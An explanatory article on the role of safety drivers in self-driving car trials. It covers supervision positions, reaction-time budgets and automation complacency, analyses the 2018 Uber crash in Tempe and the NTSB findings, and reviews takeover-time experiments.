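# Safety drivers in autonomous vehicle trials: what they prevent and how they affect public trust

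## What a safety driver does

A safety driver is a trained person who sits in the driver's seat of a self-driving car during trials, watches how it drives, and can brake or steer at any moment. Their job is to prevent crashes that the unfinished system would otherwise cause. Companies also call them "vehicle operators" or "specialists". Firms that develop self-driving cars usually put a safety driver on board when they begin testing on public roads, and stop using one once they judge that the car can manage alone.

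A safety driver watches an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set limits of place, speed and weather. That task includes steering, braking, watching the road, recognising what is on it and choosing a response. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation), and only Levels 3 to 5 count as an ADS. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, but the driver supervises throughout and must be ready to take control "with or without warning", according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. At Level 3 the ADS does all the driving but may issue a takeover request, a warning to take control, and its designers rely on the person to respond.

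A Level 4 system has to cope even when nobody responds, for instance by slowing down, stopping or pulling over, but only within its limits. In 2019, Waymo, now the leading American robotaxi company, limited its system to part of the Phoenix area, roads of up to 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or dust storms, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020).

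Level 4 trials use safety drivers, even though a Level 4 system is meant to drive without one, because SAE's levels describe the role that designers intend for a system, whatever its actual performance. A prototype counts as Level 4 on its first day on the road, long before anyone has shown that it can handle the road alone, so it needs a safety driver until then.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), an industry guide, gives a safety driver two duties: to anticipate a failure and to control the car during one. Someone who is steering knows what the car is about to do, but a safety driver has to predict what the automated driving system (ADS) will do next and judge whether it is wrong, all without steering or using the pedals. After a takeover, the change of control from the ADS to a person,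 the safety driver drives the car as an ordinary driver would.

The owner of a Level 2 car has a similar task on paper, which is to watch and be ready to step in, but the car is a commercial product and the owner usually has no special training for the task. The consortium wants testing companies to teach safety drivers the known limitations of each software version, rehearse failures with them on a closed course, ban personal phones in the car, and allow a fifteen-minute break for every two hours of automated driving. It also wants companies to recruit people who like new technology but expect it to fail.

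Under the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023), safety drivers in Britain should monitor both the road and the vehicle's systems so that they can take over even without a takeover request. According to the change log of the department's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), a June 2026 revision simplified and clarified the requirements for safety drivers.

### Four places to supervise from

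A supervisor can work from three positions other than the driver's seat, but each gives them less of the view, fewer of the controls or less time to respond.

| Position | View | Controls | Speed of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | Road ahead and mirrors; feels the car move | Brake, accelerator, steering, gear selector | Human reaction time only |
| Front passenger seat | Nearly the same, with mirrors set for someone else | A command to stop | Human reaction time, then an automated stop |
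| Following car | Test car from behind and traffic around it | None without a radio link | Slower: the person must infer the error from outside |
| Remote centre | Camera pictures, perhaps sound | Advice only, or full control | Human reaction time plus network delay, if anyone is watching |

A safety monitor is an employee in the passenger seat who can order the car to stop but lacks the normal pedals and wheel. Tesla used safety monitors in its first robotaxis in Austin. A monitor may react as quickly as a safety driver but can only stop the car, which helps if it has failed to detect a pedestrian but is a poor response if it is already standing on a railway crossing. The British code accepts a supervisor with only an emergency stop control if the vehicle is limited to 15 mph and kept off public roads. Passengers could easily mistake a safety monitor for an attendant, a staff member on board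 to reassure or help them, who may or may not be able to control the vehicle.

Supervision from a following vehicle dates back to at least August 1921, when a crew in an army truck controlled a car by radio from thirty metres behind it at an air base in Ohio. The Law Commission of England and Wales mentions this case in its 2023 advice to the British government on remote driving. A person in a following vehicle can see the test car's brake lights and its place in the lane, but the test car hides part of the road ahead, and the person may well not notice an error until they see its result. One advantage unique to this position is that the following vehicle separates the test car from the traffic behind.

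Staff in a remote centre either advise the ADS while it keeps driving (remote assistance) or steer and brake the car themselves (remote driving). Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports about 70 assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for about every 43 cars. An agent can't watch that many cars closely enough to react when a pedestrian steps out in front of one. The agents instead help with slower problems, such as finding a path around an obstacle. Only a separate team in the United States can move a car, and only after it has stopped, The Star reported in *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). It is hard to say how much the cars rely on remote help, because none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions on the subject disclosed how often its remote staff intervene, according to Axios'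 *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

A remote driver may watch one car continuously, but only through a screen. The Law Commission noted that the driver loses depth perception, the sensation of acceleration, and the slight change in steering that indicates an icy road. The picture also arrives late, and a varying delay can be harder to drive with than a steady one. If the connection drops, the simplest fallback is for the car to brake and hold its course, which on a bend can carry it into oncoming traffic. Another concern is that remote drivers, whom a crash cannot hurt, may have to fight the feeling that they are playing a video game. SAE's committee left remote test drivers out of *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* on the ground that too little was known to offer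 even preliminary guidance.

### The steps of an intervention

Suppose a test car is heading for a pedestrian whom the ADS has failed to detect. Before the safety driver can prevent the crash, the fault must become visible from where the driver sits. The driver must then notice it, decide what to do, and move a foot or hand to the control. The brakes then engage and slow the car.

The time budget is the number of seconds between the moment a hazard can be noticed and the last moment at which braking or steering still avoids the crash. This definition already allows for the car's response: a car that needs fifteen metres to stop reaches its last moment for braking fifteen metres before the pedestrian. The rest is available to the human, and the intervention succeeds if

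noticing + deciding + moving < time budget.

A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at rate *a* can stop before a stationary obstacle at distance *d* if it starts braking within a time of *d*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*). For example, at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), with hard braking of 7.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 15 metres to stop. If a pedestrian comes into view at 60 metres, the car covers the 45 metres to the last braking point in 3 seconds. At twice the speed, it would need all 60 metres to stop, so braking would have to start immediately.

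An ordinary driver would have those 3 seconds, but a safety driver may have fewer. The safety driver has to notice that the car is failing to slow down, which shows only once the car has passed the point where it would normally begin to brake. An ADS that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, would begin 37.5 metres from the pedestrian. The last braking point is 22.5 metres, or 1.5 seconds, further on, so half of the 3 seconds has passed before the safety driver can see anything wrong.

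A takeover request could give the driver back some of this time, but only if the ADS detects its own failure. A second crew member, whom the consortium recommends for early tests, can watch the system's displays while the safety driver watches the road. Network delay leaves a remote driver less time to react. The Verge quoted Waymo's figures for the delay on its assistance links as about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 15 metres per second, a remotely driven car would travel nearly four metres during a delay of 250 milliseconds.

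Safety drivers can also give themselves more time by keeping a foot over the brake and taking over as soon as they have doubts. They will then sometimes take over when the car would have handled the situation without them.

### Which crashes a supervisor can prevent

Safety drivers are best placed to correct slow, visible errors by the automated driving system (ADS), such as drifting towards a kerb, creeping into a junction when the car should wait, or heading for a lane closed by roadworks. In these cases, an attentive driver has several seconds to react, and the correction is obvious.

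A safety driver has almost no time to react to a sudden swerve at speed, or to a vehicle that runs a red light from behind a parked lorry. Rear-end collisions are also hard to avoid, because the safety driver is looking forward and often has nowhere to go. Schwall and colleagues list fourteen actual rear-end collisions in Waymo's Phoenix operations in 2019 and 2020. In all of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo, and in eight the Waymo was stationary. Thirteen of the fourteen Waymos had a trained operator in the driver's seat.

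Safety drivers can also cause crashes. Schwall and colleagues describe a hypothetical car that slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The safety driver decides that the pedestrian does not mean to cross and resumes speed. If the driver has misread the pedestrian, they have overruled a correct response. Needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. The handover is also risky if the driver is unsure whether the ADS is still on, so the consortium wants drivers to learn to recognise when this happens.

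Crashes that a supervisor has prevented are hard to count because they did not happen. One possible measure is the number of disengagements, but definitions vary. In the broad sense, a disengagement is any event that ends automated driving during a trip, including a change of driver or a rest break. California's rules for test vehicles cover only those that involve a failure or a safety need, and the consortium found the word so ambiguous that it stopped using it. Waymo's researchers used counterfactual simulation, a computer replay that estimates what would have happened had the person not taken over. More than 99.9% of the disengagements they replayed led to no contact in the simulation, so a raw count of takeovers is a very poor guide to the number of crashes prevented. The researchers acknowledge that the replays are limited by their reliance on a model of how other road users would have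 reacted.

The condition for success also assumes that the safety driver is paying attention. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues, 2023), drawing on earlier work, expresses the rate of failures that get past both the ADS and its supervisor as the rate at which the ADS fails multiplied by the share of failures the supervisor misses. The two factors are linked by automation complacency, which is poorer monitoring of an automated system by its supervisor, typically because the system rarely fails. In a hypothetical trial, an ADS fails once in 1,000 miles and its supervisor misses one failure in 100, so one failure gets through every 100,000 miles. If engineers then make the ADS fail a tenth as often, but the supervisor grows used to uneventful days and misses one failure in five, one gets through every 50,000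 miles, twice as often as before.

Gerling Konrad and colleagues studied attention in seven people who acted as safety drivers over 25 laps of a route in Sydney. They compared the direction of each person's head with the positions of nearby cars and pedestrians at a busy junction. They classed attention as low on 10 of the laps and found that it declined as people got used to the technology. This is weak evidence of how often attention lapses, because the method sorts laps into a better and a worse group and would probably have classed some as low in any case. The stakes are still high, since a safety driver was at the wheel when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

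### From supervised tests to empty cars

Developers usually introduce driverless cars in stages. They test the software on benches and in simulation, then on a closed track, and only then on public roads, where the first cars have a safety driver and often a second crew member. Driverless trips come next, with no one on board who is expected to drive, though remote staff may still help. Companies commonly carry their own employees before the public, and in some places they need a new permit for each stage. The stages overlap. In early 2020, Waymo's services around Phoenix provided 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, 5% to 10% of them with nobody behind the wheel. Without a safety driver, more depends on the remote centre. Senator Markey's office (2026), which ran the inquiry into the seven companies, argued that a car without a human backup needs far stricter remote safeguards than a car with one.

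### Fewer incidents, more trust?

The industry tends to treat whether supervision reduces incidents and whether it raises trust as a single question. The consortium, for example, believes that good practice with test drivers "can reduce risk and engender public trust". Schwall and colleagues are more careful to separate the two, and treat public acceptance as something that Waymo needs as well as safe driving.

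A safety driver's effect on safety can differ from their effect on public trust because passengers cannot see most of what makes a safety driver effective. Passengers can hardly tell whether the driver is alert or daydreaming, and they cannot see how much time the driver would have to take over. An attendant with no controls might therefore reassure them just as well. Good supervision could also damage trust. An abrupt takeover may frighten the passengers it protects, and people may take a human in the driver's seat as a sign that the company doubts its own car.

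If the crashes that remain are mostly collisions from behind, removing the safety driver may barely change the crash rate but make riders feel much less safe, at least on their first trip. The UK government seems to expect familiarity to help in the longer run. Its *Interacting with self-driving vehicles* presents small pilots without a safety driver as a way for the public to gain confidence in the vehicles.

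## The fatal Uber test crash in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted with its own automated driving system. A safety driver sat at the wheel with working brakes and steering. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

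The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents but cannot make rules. For its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), investigators combined the car's logs with phone records and video from a camera facing the safety driver. This let them compare what the automated driving system had detected with where the driver was looking at the same moment.

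### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. It was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit. The woman was crossing from the car's left, at a place with street lighting but no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
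| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, about 350 feet ahead, and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Class alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Class changes to bicycle; path predicted first as stationary, then as along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; ADS plans to steer around it | Looking down |
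| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; ADS recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds; ADS plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | ADS disengages | Begins to steer, at 39 mph |

The ADS detected the woman early enough but failed to predict where she was going. It based its predictions on an object's previous positions and on how objects of that class usually move. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions. It predicted that unknown objects would stay where they were and that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. As a result, it processed a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, none of them heading into the car's path.

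Even if the software had correctly classified her as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted her path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and could predict such a crossing only if it had continuously tracked the person as a pedestrian. Yet Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way, and the company trained them for it on a closed course with motorised dummies.

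The ADS detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and began what Uber called "action suppression". For one second it held back braking while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber had introduced this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause was also meant to give the safety driver time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the pause began.

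After the pause, the ADS would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely within its braking limits, not merely to soften an impact. Since it could no longer avoid the woman, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown with 0.2 seconds left. The car had already slowed a little, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

Uber limited automated braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach maximum automated braking. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that even if the ADS had started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph. This estimate is not the NTSB's, and it ignores any delay in the brakes themselves. It suggests that the late recognition and the slow build-up of braking mattered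 at least as much as the pause.

Uber required its safety drivers to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal. The video shows that the driver in Tempe looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for nearly 11 minutes, or 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later. In roughly the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

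The safety driver told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet that controlled the test system. The video shows her taking a phone out of a backpack before the drive and placing it in the bottom of the console. The tablet logged no input from her during the last 19 minutes. According to the streaming company's records, her account played a television show throughout the trip. The phone was out of the camera's view while she was driving, so the evidence that she was watching the show comes from these records and the direction of her gaze.

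### How long an attentive driver would have had

When the radar first detected the woman, the car was still on a bend, where drivers mostly look along their own lane. The NTSB therefore also considered a later starting point, 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car came out of the bend. The car was then 243 feet from the point of impact, and the woman was just entering the lane to its left. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment.

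The formula for a stationary obstacle, *d*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*), gives a longer time. The car was travelling at 44 mph, or 64.5 feet per second. In police tests of the road surface, it could brake at an average of 0.92 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, which is 29.6 feet per second squared. The stopping distance is then

*v*²/(2*a*) = 64.5²/(2 × 29.6) ≈ 70 feet.

This leaves 173 feet to cover before braking has to start, which takes 173/64.5, or about 2.7 seconds.

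The NTSB did not publish this second figure, although the calculation uses only NTSB numbers. The agency appears to have reached its own figure of 1.9 seconds by subtracting the car's stopping time, about 2.1 seconds, from the 3.9 seconds before impact. That method underestimates the time available, because the 3.9 seconds apply only if the car does not brake, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. The car would travel 70 feet while stopping, about half as far as it would go in the same time at 44 mph. The NTSB's conclusion that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time is therefore better supported than its 1.9-second figure suggests.

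A safety driver would have had slightly less time, since she first had to see that the car was failing to slow down. If the ADS normally braked at a gentle 3 metres per second squared, the failure would have been noticeable about half a second after the bend, with about 2.2 seconds left. Uber's instructions may have reduced that time further. According to the NTSB, the company expected safety drivers to step in during such emergencies only when a collision was imminent, which discourages them from taking over at the first doubt.

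Even a moderate slowdown, without a complete stop, might have given the woman time to walk clear of the car's path. The safety driver looked up about one second before impact, which was too late to stop because the car would have had to start braking at least 1.1 seconds or so before impact.

These calculations assume that the woman was visible. On video from the forward-facing cameras, she emerges from the dark only about two seconds before impact. Even an attentive driver who could see no more than the video shows would have had less than a second to start braking. Four nights later, police repeated the approach under the same lighting, with an officer in dark clothes holding a bicycle. The officer driving the car could see the one with the bicycle from 637 feet away. The driver was travelling at only 5 mph and knew to look for someone, so the test probably overstates how soon an ordinary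 driver would have noticed the woman. NTSB investigators at the site found the road much better lit than it looks on video, and they found nothing that would have blocked the driver's view. The exact time available to react is uncertain, but the darkness does not explain why a driver who was looking at the console failed to see the woman.

### The protections Uber had removed

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The safety driver sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while a second person beside them with a laptop followed the car's planned path and recorded anything unusual. In September and October, about five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to the safety driver. It had installed a tablet that made recording events easier, and using one person per car allowed it to run more cars.

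The change gave the remaining safety driver another reason to look away from the road. It also removed a second observer, though that colleague would have spent part of the time looking at a laptop. The colleague may have mattered more as a check on behaviour, because the safety driver seems unlikely to have streamed a television show for a whole trip with a co-worker in the next seat.

Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever the ADS was driving. It did this because the Volvo's radars and Uber's used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems.

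Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems switched on, in 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the simulation, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and automatic braking would have begun at 1.4 seconds. Even if the automatic braking had failed, the safety driver would have had about 1.4 seconds between the warning and the last braking point, compared with none after the alert she actually heard.

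Volvo had an interest in the result of its simulation, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Its pedestrian braking was designed for speeds up to 43 mph, almost exactly the speed of the car. The result has some independent support from Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, which recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Automatic braking would very likely have saved the woman or made the impact much less severe, even with the safety driver looking at her phone.

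Uber could also have discovered the phone use from its cabin cameras, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 safety drivers who had broken the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its written policy called for dismissal. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the driver in Tempe before the crash. She had completed the test route 73 times with the ADS on, had never received a reprimand and had recently earned a performance reward.

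The fleet's crash record gave little indication of the danger. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle struck the test car in 33 of these, 25 of them rear-end collisions and 8 sideswipes. In two more, a pedestrian vandalised a stationary car. The test car struck something in only two cases. In one, it hit a bent post that stuck out from a bicycle lane. In the other, the safety driver took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car.

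As with Waymo's rear-end collisions around Phoenix, a safety driver could have done little about most of these incidents. Most were caused by other people's mistakes, and they are almost no help in estimating how often the ADS failed to recognise a hazard or how often a safety driver missed the failure. A record of close calls and the drivers' attention would have been more useful. In a statement attached to the NTSB report, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, suggested that Uber had itself become complacent and had removed the second person partly because testing was going so well.

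Arizona did not make up for these gaps. An order the governor had signed less than three weeks before the crash required companies to file a safety statement only if they tested with nobody in the car. Since Uber always had a safety driver on board, it filed nothing, and the state never asked how the company kept that person attentive.

### Was the safety driver to blame?

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing its drivers too little and failing to guard against automation complacency, and it traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired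 by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

The board does not assign legal blame, and the law bars its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

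The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly protect the technology, and the company behind it, from responsibility.

Much of the Tempe case fits this description. Uber designed a system that could not anticipate a common hazard, switched off the car's emergency braking and left one person to catch whatever went wrong. The system alerted her too late for her to do anything. Laboratory studies also consistently find that people do this kind of job badly. It seems unfair to give someone that job, remove the support that made it easier and then treat the resulting failure as hers alone.

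However, she placed the phone in the console before the drive, streamed a television show on it, and looked towards it throughout the trip, although Uber banned phones and Arizona law forbade drivers to watch video. Her control over the car was not especially limited, since she could have braked at any time and would probably have had at least two seconds to do so if she had been watching the road. Elish's idea describes the last 1.2 seconds well, but it describes her earlier choices less well.

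The NTSB called the safety driver's 26.5-second glance a "clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction", but also described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Both explanations could be right if dozens of uneventful trips had convinced her that watching a show was safe. Complacency would then explain why she took the risk, but it would not mean that she could not help it, since many safety drivers presumably become bored and complacent without starting a video.

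The safety driver's responsibility does not reduce Uber's, because either could probably have prevented the death. An attentive driver would probably have braked in time, and working emergency braking would probably have saved the pedestrian even with an inattentive driver. Uber had also caught 18 other drivers using phones, so it could foresee that this might happen again. The criminal case considered what one person did on one night. Trial designers would learn more from asking why every remaining protection failed when one employee was distracted.

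### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. A week later, Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test self-driving cars in the state, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop near its headquarters in Pittsburgh, with new rules for its safety drivers, whom it now called "mission specialists".

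| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours, with a break after 4.5 | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
| Checks on attention | Occasional review of recorded video | Camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor |
| Phone policy | Part of a general booklet | Separate document that each employee signs |
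| Volvo's emergency braking | Off while the ADS drives | On |

The new camera system sounds an alert when the safety driver looks away from the road for several seconds. It would probably have sounded many times before the Tempe crash, and a supervisor could have ended the trip. The second person went back to recording events, so the safety driver only had to watch the road and the car.

The lower speed may have been the change that helped the safety driver most. With the same braking, the car stops in about 23 feet at 25 mph, compared with 70 feet at 44 mph. A driver who first saw a pedestrian 243 feet away would have about 6 seconds to start braking in time to stop, compared with 2.7 seconds at 44 mph. But a company that tests at 25 mph on a one-mile loop learns less about how its cars handle faster roads, so the lower speed cannot replace the other protections for long.

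Uber also changed the ADS so that it kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed and accounted for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The company removed the one-second pause, let the car brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact, and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. Uber's engineers moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command took priority. These last two changes solved the problems that had led the companies to switch off the Volvo's emergency braking, and Uber made them within nine months of the crash.

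In Uber's simulation, software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is encouraging, but the engineers knew which crash they had to prevent, and the simulation cannot show how the software would handle an unfamiliar hazard. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had planned some of its technical and operational changes before the crash.

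The company also created a separate safety department, independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars, and hired managers with long experience in safety. It began setting up a safety management system, a formal way of identifying risks and checking that the measures against them work. It expected the work to take four to five years.

### The recommendations and the regulator's answer

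The NTSB (2019) issued six recommendations in December and asked for replies within 90 days. It asked Uber to finish its safety management system. It asked Arizona to require every company that wanted to test self-driving cars to submit an application that included a plan for dealing with inattentive safety drivers, and to have a group of experts review the application before granting a permit. It also asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing officials, to encourage other states to do the same.

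The remaining two recommendations went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety. NHTSA already invited developers to publish reports on how they kept their testing safe, but it neither required these reports nor assessed them. By the time the NTSB reported on its investigation, 16 companies had submitted safety reports, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB wanted NHTSA to require the reports and evaluate them, including the arrangements for monitoring safety drivers.

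NHTSA (2020) declined the recommendations in a letter of 6 March, in which its acting administrator wrote that developers did not agree on how to judge the safety of an ADS from such information. He considered voluntary reports "the best and quickest way" to promote openness and safety, and said the agency would reconsider the recommendations when there was more agreement. He nevertheless asked the NTSB to classify the reply as acceptable.

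The board's chairman, Sumwalt (2019), had already addressed part of this argument in the Senate. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, he accepted that there was no standard "vision test" for an ADS and argued that regulators therefore needed to look at a company's safety measures as a whole. He also argued that a compulsory assessment would help states decide whether to allow testing.

NHTSA had a reasonable case for waiting to set standards for how well an ADS must detect pedestrians, because companies could pass a poor test without making their cars safer. That objection is much weaker for safety drivers. Officials don't need an agreed measure of ADS performance to ask whether a company monitors its drivers' attention, how long it leaves them at the wheel or whether it has switched off the car's emergency braking. In Uber's case, the answers would have revealed most of the weaknesses that the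 NTSB found after the crash.

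## Experiments on how quickly and how well people take over

An attentive safety driver in Tempe would probably have had about two seconds to start braking. For well over a decade, researchers have studied how quickly and how well people take over, mostly with volunteers in driving simulators, but they usually test an easier task. The simulated car detects that it has reached its limits and issues a takeover request, and the researchers time the driver's response. In a silent failure, the ADS does not detect its own mistake and gives no warning, so the supervisor has to notice the mistake first. Silent failures are the main reason for putting a person in the driver's seat, since an ADS that detects its limits can often slow down and stop by itself.

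### After a takeover request

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate action, such as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its range. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 520 cases, Zhang and colleagues found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found no single takeover time that applies in all situations. People respond faster in an emergency and more slowly in dense traffic, and a minority take much longer than the average.

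One of the experiments in the review, by Körber and colleagues (2016), separates the effect of traffic from that of a second task. The car was travelling at 120 km/h (75 mph), and the request came seven seconds before it would reach the hazard. The younger drivers had these average takeover times:

| Traffic | No other task | Phone conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.58 s | 2.76 s |
| Medium | 3.32 s | 3.70 s |
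| Heavy | 3.52 s | 3.66 s |

Heavy traffic added about 0.9 seconds to takeover times, and the conversation added at most 0.4. Older drivers had similar times. The standard deviations were about one second, so a driver two standard deviations slower than average in heavy traffic needed roughly six seconds.

A phone conversation leaves the eyes free, and tasks that occupy the eyes or hands may matter more. Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues (2021), in *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology*, tested such tasks in a real car on a track, with 14 people who were new to automated driving. The participants named the colours of words on a phone, searched for screws in a bag of chocolate balls or typed a text backwards until the car asked them to take over. Their reaction times depended on the task and on the car's speed, which was either 30 or 50 km/h. Safety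 drivers are not supposed to have a second task, but Uber gave its drivers one by having them work alone and use the tablet while supervising the car.

Drivers also respond differently when they have more warning. Takeover researchers measure the warning from the takeover request until the car would reach the hazard at its current speed. This includes the time needed for braking, so it is longer than the driver's time budget. At 100 km/h, with hard braking of 7.5 metres per second squared, a seven-second warning leaves a time budget of about five seconds.

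In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers took an average of 2.1 seconds to take over after a five-second warning and 2.9 seconds after a seven-second one. Wu and colleagues (2024) found that takeover time rose from 2.1 seconds with a three-second warning to 3.5 seconds with an eleven-second one, but rose no further with fifteen seconds. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how much time people think they have. Drivers who respond quickly to a short warning may respond poorly, because they act before understanding the situation and may brake or steer too hard.

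In the experiments that Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended warnings were 5 to 15 seconds long. On average, these give drivers 2.65 seconds to take over and another 6 to deal with the hazard. They also propose that takeovers get worse again if the warning is too long, partly because drivers may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. This is still a hypothesis, and their proposed measure of a good takeover includes comfort and efficiency as well as safety, so it gives little reason to worry about warning a safety driver too early.

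The Tempe driver had much less time than these recommendations call for, since the car came out of the bend only 3.9 seconds before impact. But an attentive safety driver there would only have had to brake, while many of the experimental drivers had to put aside another task and some had to change lanes.

The speed and quality of a takeover also seem to depend on different things. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) put 57 licensed drivers through nine simulated takeovers each, varying the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task. The car beeped seven seconds before it would reach a crash ahead, and the driver had to change lanes to avoid it. Drivers who understood the traffic around them responded sooner. The quality of the manoeuvre depended more on their spare capacity, meaning how far their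 ability exceeded the demands of the situation. A company that records only its safety drivers' reaction times could therefore miss those who respond quickly but steer badly.

The time a takeover requires also depends on the kind of hazard. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), a simulator experiment with 38 drivers, compared a pedestrian who walks into the road and stops there with a crashed car that blocks a lane. Drivers took an average of 15 seconds from first touching the controls to clearing the pedestrian, and between 8 and 9 seconds with the crashed car. The hazards themselves probably account for much of this gap, because a driver can steer past a wreck but may have to stop for a pedestrian. A conversation or a memory task beforehand made no significant difference to these times, but the simulator recorded the car's movements only once a second, which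 is too coarse to reveal small delays. Still, the gap between the two hazards suggests that a company should test its safety drivers on several kinds of failure, because performance on one may be a poor guide to performance on the others.

### When no warning comes

Silent failures are harder to study because there is no takeover request from which to time the driver's response. Victor and colleagues staged one on a test track in *Automation expectation mismatch* (2018). Participants supervised a car that had driven reliably until it failed to respond to an obstacle. Some crashed into the obstacle even though their eyes were on the road and their hands were on the wheel.

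Supervisors may watch a car drive into an obstacle without stopping it because they have seen it brake for hundreds of others and have good reason to expect that it will brake for this one. Before they act, they have to notice that the car isn't braking and judge whether it is merely late or won't brake at all. They have to do this in the "deciding" part of the time budget, which may be only a second or two. An ordinary driver who sees the same obstacle doesn't have to make this judgment, because nobody else is going to brake.

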